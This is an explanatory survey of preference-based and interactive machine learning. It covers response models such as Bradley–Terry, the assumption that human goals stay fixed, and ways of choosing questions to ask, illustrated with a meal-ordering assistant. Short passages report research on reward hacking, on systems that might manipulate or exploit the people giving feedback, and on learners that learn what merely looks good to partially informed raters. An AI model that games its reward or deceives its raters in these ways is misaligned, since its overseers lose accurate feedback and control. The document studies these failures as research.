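# Interactive and preference-based machine learning under changing human goals

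## The problem of learning an objective from a person

In interactive and preference-based machine learning, a computer system asks a person questions, works out from the answers what that person wants, and changes its behaviour to match. Most commonly, the system offers two options and asks which is better. Researchers have used this approach to teach simulated robots to move. Recommender systems similarly use likes and dislikes to work out what people want, and developers train large language models (the programs behind chatbots) on people's comparisons between alternative responses. Most of these methods assume that the person's goals stay the same while the system learns, but people change their minds, sometimes partly because of the system's own behaviour.

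### Why ask instead of specify

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward that measures how well it is doing. A designer normally writes the rule that computes this reward. In a video game, the score is often enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two harder examples, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg with a robot. For the egg, the rule would have to turn the robot's sensor readings into a high number when the egg is properly scrambled and a low number otherwise, and it is not clear how to write such a rule.

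A designer can usually write a reward function that roughly approximates the intended objective, but a system that maximises it may drift away from what the designer had in mind. Researchers call this reward hacking. Examples in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) include agents that accumulate intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) notes that even writing a reward function that works often requires a lot of knowledge about the task, and that the designer has to consider how the function affects the speed of learning as well as the result.

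The obvious alternative is to show the machine what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward rule from demonstrations, but it needs somebody who can give them, and few people can steer a robot that has many joints and a body unlike their own. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) mentions a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert to fly but may not take one to judge. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) starts from swarm robotics, where the human expert can hardly write the rule or demonstrate the behaviour but can still rank what the robots do. Kaufmann and colleagues stress that several different reward rules often explain the same demonstration, and that people do not always demonstrate what they would want a machine to do.

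These methods therefore rely on people's ability to recognise good behaviour when they see it, which is limited. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a continuing debate about whether a system trained on human judgements might learn to exploit mistakes in them, or to manipulate the person into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy. The designer doesn't have to write a rule for good behaviour, but someone still has to decide how to interpret the judgements.

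### The basic loop

A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes or behaviour by how much a person wants them, and the learner tries to infer it. A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its actions or responses. A *query* is a question for the person, most often which of two options they prefer. A *response model* is an assumption about how likely each answer is, given what the person wants. The *prior* is the probability the learner assigns to each possible reward function before it sees any answers, and the *posterior* is the probability it assigns after taking the answers into account.

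Suppose an assistant can order a healthy dinner or a tasty one, and its designers do not know which quality a new user cares about. They therefore give it both hypotheses without favouring either.

| What the user cares about | Starting probability | Value of the healthy meal minus value of the tasty meal |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 50% | +2 |
| Taste | 50% | −2 |

The preferred meal is worth 2 arbitrary units more than the other under either hypothesis. At the start, the expected difference between the meals is zero, so the assistant might as well choose a meal at random or ask the person.

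Suppose the system asks, and the user picks the healthy meal. How much this should shift the probabilities depends on the response model. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) uses a simple model in which each type of question has a fixed rate of wrong answers. If users give the wrong answer one time in five, a user who cares about health has an 80% chance of picking the healthy meal, and a user who cares about taste has a 20% chance. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance, giving 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for health and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for taste. Rescaling these numbers to add up to one gives a posterior of 80% for health and 20% for taste.

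The healthy meal's expected reward is higher by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 units, so an assistant that maximises expected reward orders it. If the assistant then asks again, a second vote for the healthy meal raises the probability of the health hypothesis to about 94%, while a vote for the tasty one brings it back to 50%.

Questions take up the user's time and patience, so the loop needs a stopping rule. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) stops asking when the expected loss from acting on the current probabilities, compared with knowing the person's true wishes, falls below a preset threshold. Large neural-network systems run a rougher version of the loop. They seldom keep a full posterior, and instead fit one or a few reward functions to all the answers so far. They usually do this with the Bradley–Terry response model, in which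 a bigger gap in reward between two options makes the person's answer more predictable. They then train the policy against the fitted reward, collect more answers about the new behaviour, and refit.

### Preferences, goals and reward functions

Preferences, goals and reward functions are easy to confuse, and the differences matter once people start changing. A preference is a comparison, such as wanting the healthy meal more than the tasty one tonight. A goal is what the user is trying to bring about, such as staying well. A reward function turns wants into numbers that a machine can add up and maximise.

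Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function *generates* a person's preferences if the person prefers one stretch of behaviour to another whenever its rewards add up to more. Many reward functions can generate the same preferences. If a user prefers one meal to another, scores of 2 and 0 predict that choice, but so do 12 and 10, or 200 and 0, so the learner cannot infer from a ranking alone how much the user cares. The size of the gap matters only when a response model links it to how consistently people answer.

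A system that knows a user's preference must still infer the goal behind it, because people with different goals can prefer the same thing. One user may choose the healthy meal to lose weight, another to please a doctor, and a third because they like vegetables, and they may choose differently from the next menu. A preference can also change while the goal stays the same, as when a user learns that the "healthy" meal is high in salt.

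Some researchers doubt that a reward function can represent a person's wants at all. A ranking of outcomes provably has a numerical representation if it obeys certain axioms of rationality. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether human preferences obey these axioms. People may have no settled ranking between things they regard as incommensurable, and they build their preferences out of reasons and values, which a single number leaves out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that reward learning suits narrow tasks, such as ordering dinner, in which people are willing to put their different values on one scale. The objection applies much more strongly to a general-purpose assistant that helps with someone's career or family.

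### Origins

Decision analysts, who help people with hard choices, were using structured questions to find out what people want before machine learning researchers took an interest in the problem. One of their methods, the standard gamble, goes back to the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. In a medical version, the analyst asks whether a patient would take a drug that cures a condition with some probability and otherwise causes a painless death, then varies the probability until the patient's answer changes. The probability at which it changes gives a value for living with the condition. The analyst has to repeat the process for each new outcome.

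Chajewska and colleagues found this procedure hard to apply to prenatal testing, where their model had more than 70 realistic outcomes. Clinicians had often avoided the problem by assuming the same values for every patient, which led them to recommend testing for all women over 35. But the best choice depended heavily on how each woman felt about the risk of miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Chajewska and colleagues stopped trying to find each patient's exact values. They started with a probability distribution over what patients might want, which could come from records of earlier patients, and asked only questions that would help with the decision. Boutilier then treated the whole interview as a sequence of decisions, in which each question takes effort to answer and may make a later one more useful.

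Software interface designers developed a separate tradition. Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen introduced the term "interactive machine learning" to that field in *Interactive machine learning* (2003), which describes Crayons, a tool for training an image classifier by painting on a picture. The user brushes over part of a hand to mark it as foreground, sees at once how the program divides up the image, and paints again where it went wrong. In *Power to the People* (2014), Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues distinguish interactive learning by its updates, which come quickly, concern one aspect of the model, and are small enough for the user to see what each correction did.

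*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) applied this kind of coaching to sequences of actions, and a fuller test followed the next year. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent learns to predict the key presses and takes whichever action it predicts will earn the most approval. Nine people trained it to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average. The best automatic methods of the time cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but needed 3,000 games or more to get there. At least a quarter of the trainers could not program. All of them were told to aim for the same game score, so the experiment shows that ordinary people can teach a goal quickly but does not test what happens when they have different goals or revise them.

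People find it hard to rate behaviour consistently on a numerical scale, and in 2011 two groups independently turned to comparisons instead. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, a robot demonstrated a behaviour and an expert ranked it against earlier ones. The program used the rankings to estimate how good any behaviour would be, then used the estimate to construct new candidate behaviours. The other founding paper, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, aimed to combine reinforcement learning with existing research on preference learning. Christiano and colleagues later applied the approach to large neural networks, with human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

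The name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became common a few years later, when developers applied the method to language models. At first it meant the same thing as preference-based reinforcement learning. Kaufmann and colleagues now use it more broadly, for any method in which human feedback, including corrections, ratings and comments in ordinary language, defines the objective.

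### Two meanings of "updating"

When researchers in all these traditions say that a system updates its objective as it learns, they usually mean that its estimate of the objective changes. Christiano and colleagues warn that their reward function may be "non-stationary" and chose training algorithms that can cope with this, but the changes are in the network's estimate. The person making the comparisons wants the same backflip from the first to the last. A system can revise its estimate many times without allowing for a person who changes their mind.

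The *stationarity assumption* is that the person's reward function stays fixed while the system learns and acts. Boutilier states explicitly that "the underlying utility function u never changes". More often, the assumption is implicit in the mathematics. The standard way to fit a reward function is to find the one that makes the full set of answers most probable. The formula does not include when each answer was given, so an answer from last year counts as much as one from this morning.

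Suppose the meal assistant's user picks the healthy meal on Monday and the tasty one on Friday. If the assistant assumes a fixed goal, one of the answers must have been a mistake, and the posterior returns to 50% whichever answer came first. A learner that allowed the goal to change would put more than half its probability on taste after Friday's answer, because that answer is more recent evidence of what the user wants now.

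There are still decent reasons to assume stationarity. Human answers are expensive, and a fixed goal lets the learner pool all of them. It also gives designers one standard for comparing policies. The assumption is also close to true in many experiments. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a task description of one or two sentences and then between half an hour and five hours of comparisons, which is little time to form new views on how a simulated robot should run.

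The assumption that a person's objective stays fixed looks weaker for a system that people use for months. In 2009, Knox and Stone suspected that a trainer's standards rise as the agent improves, so that the same move earns less approval later on. They had not tested this, but they chose a learning algorithm that could follow such a shift, and they listed the freedom to change the desired behaviour among the benefits of their approach. Amershi and colleagues describe a small classroom case in which music students trained a program to turn gestures into sound, and some of them changed their own goals to suit what the program seemed able to learn.

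More recent work treats stationarity, the assumption that a person's wants don't change, as a problem. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call the assumption unrealistic and find it throughout current methods for making AI systems act as people want. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, list the evolution of human values, society and AI itself as one of three core challenges for such methods. Part of the solution is technical and involves modeling how wants change. Boutilier's model already includes a rule for how the person's wants change from one moment to the next, but he sets it to "no change". Cai and colleagues describe models in which values do change and the system observes them only indirectly.

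Even with a better model of how a person's goals change, designers must choose which goals an assistant should follow. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. Even with an accurate record of what Alice wanted on both occasions, the assistant's designers would still have to decide which request it should follow.

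## What an answer reveals about what someone wants

Before designers can decide which of Alice's requests should count, their assistant must infer what she wants from what she says and does. This is hard even when a person's goals never change, because people press the wrong button, lose interest, and judge things they can only partly see. A learner therefore can't assume that an answer accurately reflects what someone wants, and needs a response model to relate the two.

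### The Bradley–Terry model

A fixed error rate, like the one-in-five rate used earlier for the meal assistant, treats every question as equally hard. But people seldom hesitate between a meal they love and one they hate, and they often waver between two they like about equally. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by making each answer depend on the difference in reward:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

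Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, e is about 2.718, and β is the *rationality parameter*, which sets how consistently the person picks the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come close to always picking the higher-reward option. With more than two options, researchers usually call the rule the Boltzmann model. Each option gets a weight of e^(β × reward), and the chance of picking it is its share of the total weight.

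Suppose the healthy meal is a salad and the tasty one is a pizza, with a gap of 2 units as before and β = 1. A user who cares about health picks the salad with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88, and a user who cares about taste picks it with probability 0.12. If the user picks the salad, Bayes' rule gives 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for health and 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 for taste, which rescale to 88% and 12%. If the user picks the salad again, the belief in health rises to 98%. Each salad pick multiplies the odds on health by e², about 7.4, and each pizza pick divides them by the same factor. With β = 0.5, the first salad pick would have raised the belief in health only to 73%.

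There are a few arguments for this formula, the Boltzmann rule, though none shows that people actually answer this way. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a person who feels the value of each option plus some random disturbance and picks whichever feels best. If the disturbances follow one particular distribution, the person's choices follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start from a person who settles for "good enough". If a modeller assumes only that the person's choices fall a certain distance short of the best on average, the Boltzmann rule requires the fewest further assumptions. The formula is also easy to fit with standard optimisation methods, which probably explains much of its popularity.

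### What comparisons leave open

Even if people did follow the formula, their comparisons would not fully determine the reward function, because they could not distinguish meal scores of 2 and 0 from scores of 12 and 10. This is harmless, since the best meal is the same either way.

The scale of the rewards is harder to infer. The formula multiplies the reward gap by β, so a gap of 2 with β = 1 and a gap of 1 with β = 2 both give an 88% chance that the user picks the salad. The assistant therefore cannot tell a careless user with a strong preference from a careful user with a mild one. It can still order the right dinner, but it may go wrong when it has to weigh the user's enjoyment against something else, such as another person's enjoyment.

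A person's mistakes can help a learner work out how strong their preferences are. Somebody who never made mistakes would pick the salad every time, whether they liked it slightly more or vastly more than the alternative. Somebody less consistent might pick it 55% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so the learner could infer the relative sizes of their preferences. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that comparisons with Boltzmann noise carry more information than perfect ones for this reason. The sizes matter whenever outcomes are uncertain, for example if an assistant must choose between a decent restaurant and one that is superb on some nights and dreadful on others. However, the proof assumes unlimited answers and noise that follows the Boltzmann formula exactly.

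A user who picks the salad 88% of the time might want pizza and reliably choose against their own wishes, which corresponds to a β of −1. Or they might want nothing in particular and pick salads out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable account of how the person turns wants into actions. They also argue that a learner can't rule out absurd explanations by preferring simple ones, because the explanation with every want reversed is about as simple as the sensible one, and some other absurd explanations are simpler still.

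Designers therefore have to assume something about how people make mistakes, because they can't learn it just by observing people. One very mild assumption is that β is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, so people must share many more assumptions of this kind.

### Reading other behaviour as a choice

People also express what they want by demonstrating a task, pushing the robot, praising it or talking to it. Jeon and colleagues interpret all of these as "reward-rational implicit choice", in which the person picks one option from a set, often without thinking of it as a set, and tends to pick options with higher reward. To use this idea, a designer must specify what else the person could have done and what each option would mean for the robot's behaviour. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of what the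 person did, and the learner applies Bayes' rule as before.

In a *demonstration*, somebody might steer a robot around a rug to its destination. They could have chosen any other route, including ones that cross the rug or stop short, so the learner can infer that they want both to protect the rug and to get the robot to its destination. If they had instead compared two routes that both reached the destination, one across the rug and one around it, their answer would have been evidence only about the rug.

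A *correction* might be a push that moves a robot's arm away from a laptop. The options are all the pushes the person could have given. The learner computes the path each push would produce by smoothly bending the robot's original path, and infers that the person prefers the path their actual push produced to the alternatives.

*Ratings* tend to depend on what people expected of the robot, so Jeon and colleagues treat a thumbs-down as a choice of the expected behaviour over the actual behaviour. This could explain the rising standards that Knox and Stone suspected in their trainers.

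For *free language*, the options are the other things the person might have said. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still. But someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so, and a learner that considers the alternative instructions can infer that the person probably wants something else.

If the pieces of evidence are independent given the person's wants, the learner can multiply their probabilities. It can also give each kind of evidence its own β. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) ran experiments with simulated and real robots. They usually set β to 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons, treating demonstrations as much noisier than comparisons. They also had 15 people teach a robot arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and many of the participants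 struggled with the controls. When the robot learned from five demonstrations alone, it sometimes put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that it did not reach for the goal in a new layout. The participants preferred a version that learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons.

The main risk with implicit options is that the designer may get them wrong. Suppose the person steered around the rug because a chair was blocking the direct route. A robot that doesn't account for the chair will infer that they care about the rug. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies such errors. Some do little harm, but in the most extreme case the person's feedback is the worst choice for their true reward among the options the robot assumes they had, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of what they want.

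### Hard cases for the model

The Bradley–Terry model gives almost no probability to a mistake on an easy question. Suppose the preferred meal is worth 8 units more than the other instead of 2, and a health-conscious user presses the wrong button. The assistant's belief that the user is health-conscious falls from 50% to 0.03%. Kaufmann and colleagues report that Christiano and colleagues addressed this problem by assuming that people follow the model 90% of the time and answer at random otherwise. With that change, the same slip lowers the belief to 5%, and getting back to 50% takes two correct answers to ordinary two-unit questions instead of four.

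**Options too alike.** Bıyık and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that asks whether its passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. Few passengers could tell the difference, so a forced choice is close to a coin toss. Their alternative is to offer a third answer, "About Equal", and to add a threshold δ for the smallest difference the person can perceive. With β = 1, the formula becomes:

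P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − (r(A) − r(B))))

The remaining probability goes to "About Equal". If δ = 1 and the options are equally good, the person picks each of them 27% of the time and "About Equal" 46% of the time. For a gap of 2, offering "About Equal" lowers the chance of a wrong answer from 12% to 5%. Bıyık and colleagues also found fewer wrong answers in simulations, but their simulated users followed this same formula. Their tests of question-asking methods on real people used forced choices.

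When a user chooses among three or more options, similar ones cause a different problem. Suppose a user likes salad and pizza equally and picks each half the time. If the menu gains a second, nearly identical pizza, the Boltzmann model predicts that the user will order salad only a third of the time. A real user would probably still order it half the time, and the learner would wrongly infer a preference for salad. This matters for demonstrations, where thousands of possible routes may differ by a few centimetres. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an alternative model in which the person first chooses a feature, such as "pizza", and then an option that has it. In its developers' experiments, this model fitted human feedback better than the standard one.

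Designers often write the reward as a weighted sum, so that in a choice between meals, a big advantage in taste can make up for a few extra calories. Some people don't choose this way. In Take The Best, a psychological model that *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) uses as one of its baselines, a person checks one feature at a time, starting with the one they consider the best guide, and chooses based on the first one that differs between the options. Someone who checks calories first will always take a bland meal with 500 calories over a delicious one with 520. A learner based on a weighted sum will infer that 20 calories matter more to this person than any difference in taste.

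If the person puts one thing before everything else, as someone with a severe allergy might, this conclusion is about right. The method in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) learns such priorities as a ranked list of reward functions, in which a lower one matters only when the higher ones are tied. But if the person looked at calories because they were in a hurry and the number was printed in bold, the learner has wrongly treated a shortcut as a goal.

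The feature a user notices most can also vary from one pair of options to the next. A user might pick salad over pizza for health, pizza over curry for price, and curry over salad for taste. No reward function can reproduce this cycle, since each meal would have to score higher than itself.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses people who judge behaviour from partial information. They compare what they believe happened, but a standard learner assumes they saw everything, so it learns what looks good to them. Telling the learner exactly what they can see, and what they believe about the rest, sometimes solves the problem. But a salty soup and a mild one might look the same on a menu. A user who never finds out which one they got will then give the same answers however much they mind salt. The paper shows that more comparisons cannot remove this kind of ambiguity.

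Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judge a short clip by the rewards collected within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested this using pairs of clips with the same difference in collected reward, and found that people's choices also depended on the situations in which the clips began and ended. A viewer may well favour a clip in which a robot has achieved nothing yet but ends beside its goal. The paper proposes that people instead judge clips by regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available.

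### How a learner becomes confident and wrong

A bad response model can lead a learner to assign high probability to conclusions it has no evidence for. Suppose a bored user answers the meal assistant's questions at random, while the assistant assumes β = 1 and a gap of 2. After ten answers, there is a 75% chance that one meal is ahead by at least two votes. In that case, the assistant assigns at least 98% probability to one hypothesis about what the user cares about.

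More answers don't help if the errors are biased in one direction. Suppose a user cares about taste but is a little embarrassed about it, and so picks the salad 60% of the time. After 50 questions, the likely split is 30 to 20 in favor of salad, and the assistant would put the odds that the user cares about health at e^20, or nearly 500 million to one. That split should have been a warning, since the model predicts about 44 to 6 for either kind of user. But an assistant that considers only these two hypotheses will choose the one that fits less badly, however poor the fit.

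Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example in which the learner gets the ranking wrong even though most people answer every question correctly. It depends on a distinction between comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value and those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A chatbot's reply may be fluent and subtly misleading, and a hurried reader will not notice. In the example, reply A is truly the best and reply C the worst, but A's advantages are hard to see, whereas anybody can see that B beats C. At one of the settings Xing considers, the numbers are:

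| Comparison | True difference in reward | People who pick the better reply |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 88% |

If people compare each pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 64% because people choose it over C by a wide margin. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives B the highest score, and collecting more answers in the same proportions only increases the learner's confidence in that result. Xing also proves that comparison data cannot in general separate what people value from what they notice. An even split between two replies might mean that they are equally good or that nobody read them properly.

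Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies, to see whether real data looks like this. The votes contained cycles, which no single reward function can reproduce, and the cycles were too large to be sampling noise. They are good evidence against a strict Bradley–Terry model but weaker evidence that attention causes them, because pooling votes from people with different tastes can also produce cycles.

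### How much the errors matter

No response model is perfect, so it matters how quickly small errors in the model become large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that when a system learns from demonstrations, a tiny error in the model can, in the worst case, make the reward estimate very wrong. However, this worst case requires a person who behaves oddly at exactly the actions the learner happened to observe. Under a smoothness condition, which roughly means that raising the reward for an option never makes people switch away from it, the expected squared error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

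Hong and colleagues then tested this on simulated people with various biases and on ten real people playing a game in which they land a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the researchers made the learner's model more like the players' real behaviour, its estimate of their objective steadily improved. This is encouraging, but the task was much simpler than inferring someone's preferences about their career. The objective was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and the researchers used one model for all ten players.

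*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that, in simulations, wrongly assuming that people follow the Boltzmann model did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a bigger one. A learner that models this short-sightedness can allow for it, but one that assumes Boltzmann choice infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

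Still, the Boltzmann model may be a better default than assuming that people act perfectly. Kaufmann and colleagues describe theoretical work on demonstrations which found that the Boltzmann model tolerates a fair range of errors, while the assumption of perfect behavior tolerates none.

### The price of a richer model

One reason not to use a more realistic model is that it may need far more data. With n options, the Bradley–Terry model has only n scores to estimate, and evidence about one pair helps to predict the others. Without that structure, each pair may need its own estimate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, when a learner picks pairs at random, any departure from the model raises the number of comparisons it needs from roughly n log n to n². For 1,000 options, that means going from about 7,000 comparisons to a million, leaving aside the other factors in both formulas.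 The result concerns large sets of options, and a slight departure makes little difference when there are only a few.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when answers come from several types of people and the learner doesn't know who is who, it cannot recover the mix of types from any finite number of comparisons between two options, and needs people to rank three or more. Xing finds that if people are half as attentive, the learner needs about four times as many answers to find out which of two options they prefer. Choosing questions for information gain doesn't make people read more carefully, but measuring how long they take to answer, or where they look, may help the learner tell indifference from inattention.

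More realistic models also require stronger assumptions. A regret model requires the learner to know the best possible behaviour, which is usually what it is trying to find out. A model of someone with partial information must specify what they believe about the parts they cannot see. Even estimating β requires questions for which the designer already knows the person's reward function. For example, the meal assistant could ask its user to pick the less salty of two dishes, count the mistakes, and use the resulting β when it asks what they would like to eat. This assumes that people are as careful when choosing dinner as when answering test questions.

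## Choosing which question to ask

A learner can also use its response model before asking a question, to predict which answers are likely and what it would learn from each. Choosing questions this way, instead of at random, is called *active querying*. It is useful because people will answer only a limited number of questions, and asking someone to choose between two almost identical pizzas uses up one of those questions while revealing little about their preferences.

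### Four ways to score a question

The simplest measure is *disagreement within an ensemble*. The designer fits several reward models to slightly different samples of the answers so far, then asks about the pair on which their predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons this way. The method suits large neural networks but misses any mistake that all the models share.

*Volume removal* picks the question expected to most reduce the sum of the learner's probabilities. This sum is taken after Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the chance of an answer, but before it rescales them to sum to one.

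*Information gain* is the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward function. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H, which for a set of probabilities p is −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. Information gain has an equivalent formula that is easier to interpret:

Information gain = H(answer) − average over reward functions r of H(answer given r)

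The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew what the person wanted, so it measures how unsure the person is when answering. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions* that a good question is therefore one whose answer the learner can't predict but the person can give easily.

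*Expected value of information* is how much the answer should improve the learner's decision, on average.

Suppose the meal assistant is back at its starting point, with even odds on health and taste, a reward gap of 2 and β = 1. It could ask whether the user prefers salad or pizza. Both answers are equally likely given these odds, so the first term is 1 bit. If the user's goal were known, the assistant could predict the answer with 88% confidence, which would leave 0.53 bits of uncertainty. The question's expected information gain is the difference, 0.47 bits.

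Now suppose the assistant considers asking about two pizzas that the user would like equally under either hypothesis. The assistant is just as unsure of the answer, so the first term is again 1 bit. But knowing what the user cares about wouldn't help it predict the answer, so the second term is also 1 bit and the information gain is zero.

The table compares the four measures on these questions. Its last row repeats the salad question after the user has picked the salad once, when the belief in health is 88%. Disagreement here is the variance in the predicted chance of one answer across an ensemble of the two hypotheses.

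| Question | Disagreement | Volume removed | Information gain | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad or pizza, at the start | 0.15 | 50% | 0.47 bits | 0.76 units |
| Two equally good pizzas, at the start | 0 | 50% | 0 bits | 0 units |
| Salad or pizza, after one vote for salad | 0.06 | 33% | 0.21 bits | 0 units |

Volume removal gives the question about the two pizzas as high a score as the salad question. Either answer to the pizza question halves the probability of both hypotheses, and rescaling then restores the original probabilities.

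Choosing by disagreement works in this case, but it doesn't account for how decisive an answer would be. Suppose two models put the chance of a particular answer at 50% and 90% for one question, and at 60% and 100% for another. The models disagree equally on both, but the second question yields 0.24 bits of information on average and the first only 0.15, because one possible answer to the second would rule out a model completely.

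A question's decision value depends on what the assistant will do next. If the right meal is worth 2 units and the wrong one nothing, guessing at the start earns 1 unit on average. After one answer, the assistant is right 88% of the time and earns an average of 1.76 units, so the question is worth 0.76 units.

In the last row, no single answer can change the order. If the user picks salad again, the assistant keeps the order, and if the user picks pizza, the belief only returns to 50%, where salad is still as good a choice as any. Two more questions together would still be worth about 0.16 units, because there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that the user picks pizza both times and the assistant switches. A system that looks only one question ahead would therefore stop too early. Boutilier's approach avoids this by planning the whole interview, but the number of possible interviews grows very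 quickly.

Information gain is a compromise because it counts everything learned from an answer, including what may matter later and what never will. If every restaurant nearby sells only salad, the salad-or-pizza question still gains 0.47 bits, even though the answer doesn't help choose tonight's dinner.

### Tests with people and robots

Bıyık and colleagues proved that volume removal, then a popular way for robots to choose questions, gives its highest possible score to a question with identical options. They argue that the method worked in practice only because its search usually failed to find the top-scoring question and returned a more informative one.

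In simulations with 100 randomly drawn reward functions, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in all four tasks. It also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random questions.

For the user study, 15 people trained a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 people trained a real robot arm. Each participant first ranked the task's features in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 comparisons, 15 from each method, in a random order that hid which method had produced each one. After each comparison, they rated its ease on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

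Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if the methods were equally easy). They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, though this difference was statistically significant only in the two simulations. Participants in the simulations then watched the behaviour that resulted from each set of answers and preferred the information-gain version (p < 0.05).

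This is good evidence that people find these questions easier than those chosen by volume removal. However, the study did not compare them with random questions, which would have been a fairer test of active querying in general. Asking people to rank the features first also probably made their goals steadier than in everyday use.

The same paper adds a stopping rule. The designer assigns each question a penalty, and the robot stops asking when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. Setting the penalties is hard because the designer must decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth. Expected value of information makes this comparison easier because it measures how much the answer would improve the dinners.

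The 2019 paper also offered a proof that choosing the best question one at a time comes close to the best possible sequence. Bıyık and colleagues no longer claim this in their 2020 follow-up. The guarantee requires questions to become less useful as answers come in, whatever those answers are, but information gain sometimes increases. In the meal example, an unexpected vote for pizza raises the value of asking again from 0.21 bits to 0.47.

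The follow-up proves that a robot should collect demonstrations before it asks questions. The robot learns the same amount from a demonstration whenever it comes, but it can choose better questions once it has seen one. In simulated driving, one demonstration and 10 questions did as well as 30 questions alone. Bad demonstrations can mislead the robot, though. On a reaching task where good demonstrations are hard to give, three did worse than one.

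The follow-up's test on a real robot arm used volume-removal questions. Participants preferred the version with questions but did not find it significantly easier to use than giving demonstrations alone. Several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each question, and one found it hard to tell what the questions were about.

### Designing a better comparison

*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) saves time by calculating the best question directly instead of scoring a long list of candidates.

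They represent a user as an ideal point in a space of options, so that a user likes an option more the closer it is to that point. In the usual version of this model, only the difference between the two options' squared distances from the ideal matters, which favours comparisons between very different things. Nadagouda and colleagues think people are also unsure when neither option is close to what they want. Their *confidence-aware response model* divides the difference by a term that grows with both distances:

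P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d_B − d_A) / (σ√(d_A² + d_B²))))

Here d_A and d_B are the squared distances, and σ sets how noisy the answers are. Suppose a user's ideal spiciness is 5 on a scale from 0 to 20. Dishes at 4 and 7 have squared distances of 1 and 4, and with σ = 0.5 the user picks the better dish 81% of the time. Dishes at 15 and 16, both far too hot, have squared distances of 100 and 121, and the user picks the better one only 57% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that uses only the difference between the squared distances, with β = 1, predicts 95% for the first pair and almost 100% for the second.

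The method then builds a question in three steps:

1. It centres the pair on its best guess of the ideal point, so that both answers are equally likely.
2. It separates the options in the direction where it is least sure of the ideal. If it knows the user's budget but not their taste for spice, it offers two dishes that differ in spiciness and cost the same.
3. It searches for the distance between them that would make the answer easiest to predict for someone who knew the ideal. This is a moderate distance, since options that are too close or too far apart both produce unreliable answers.

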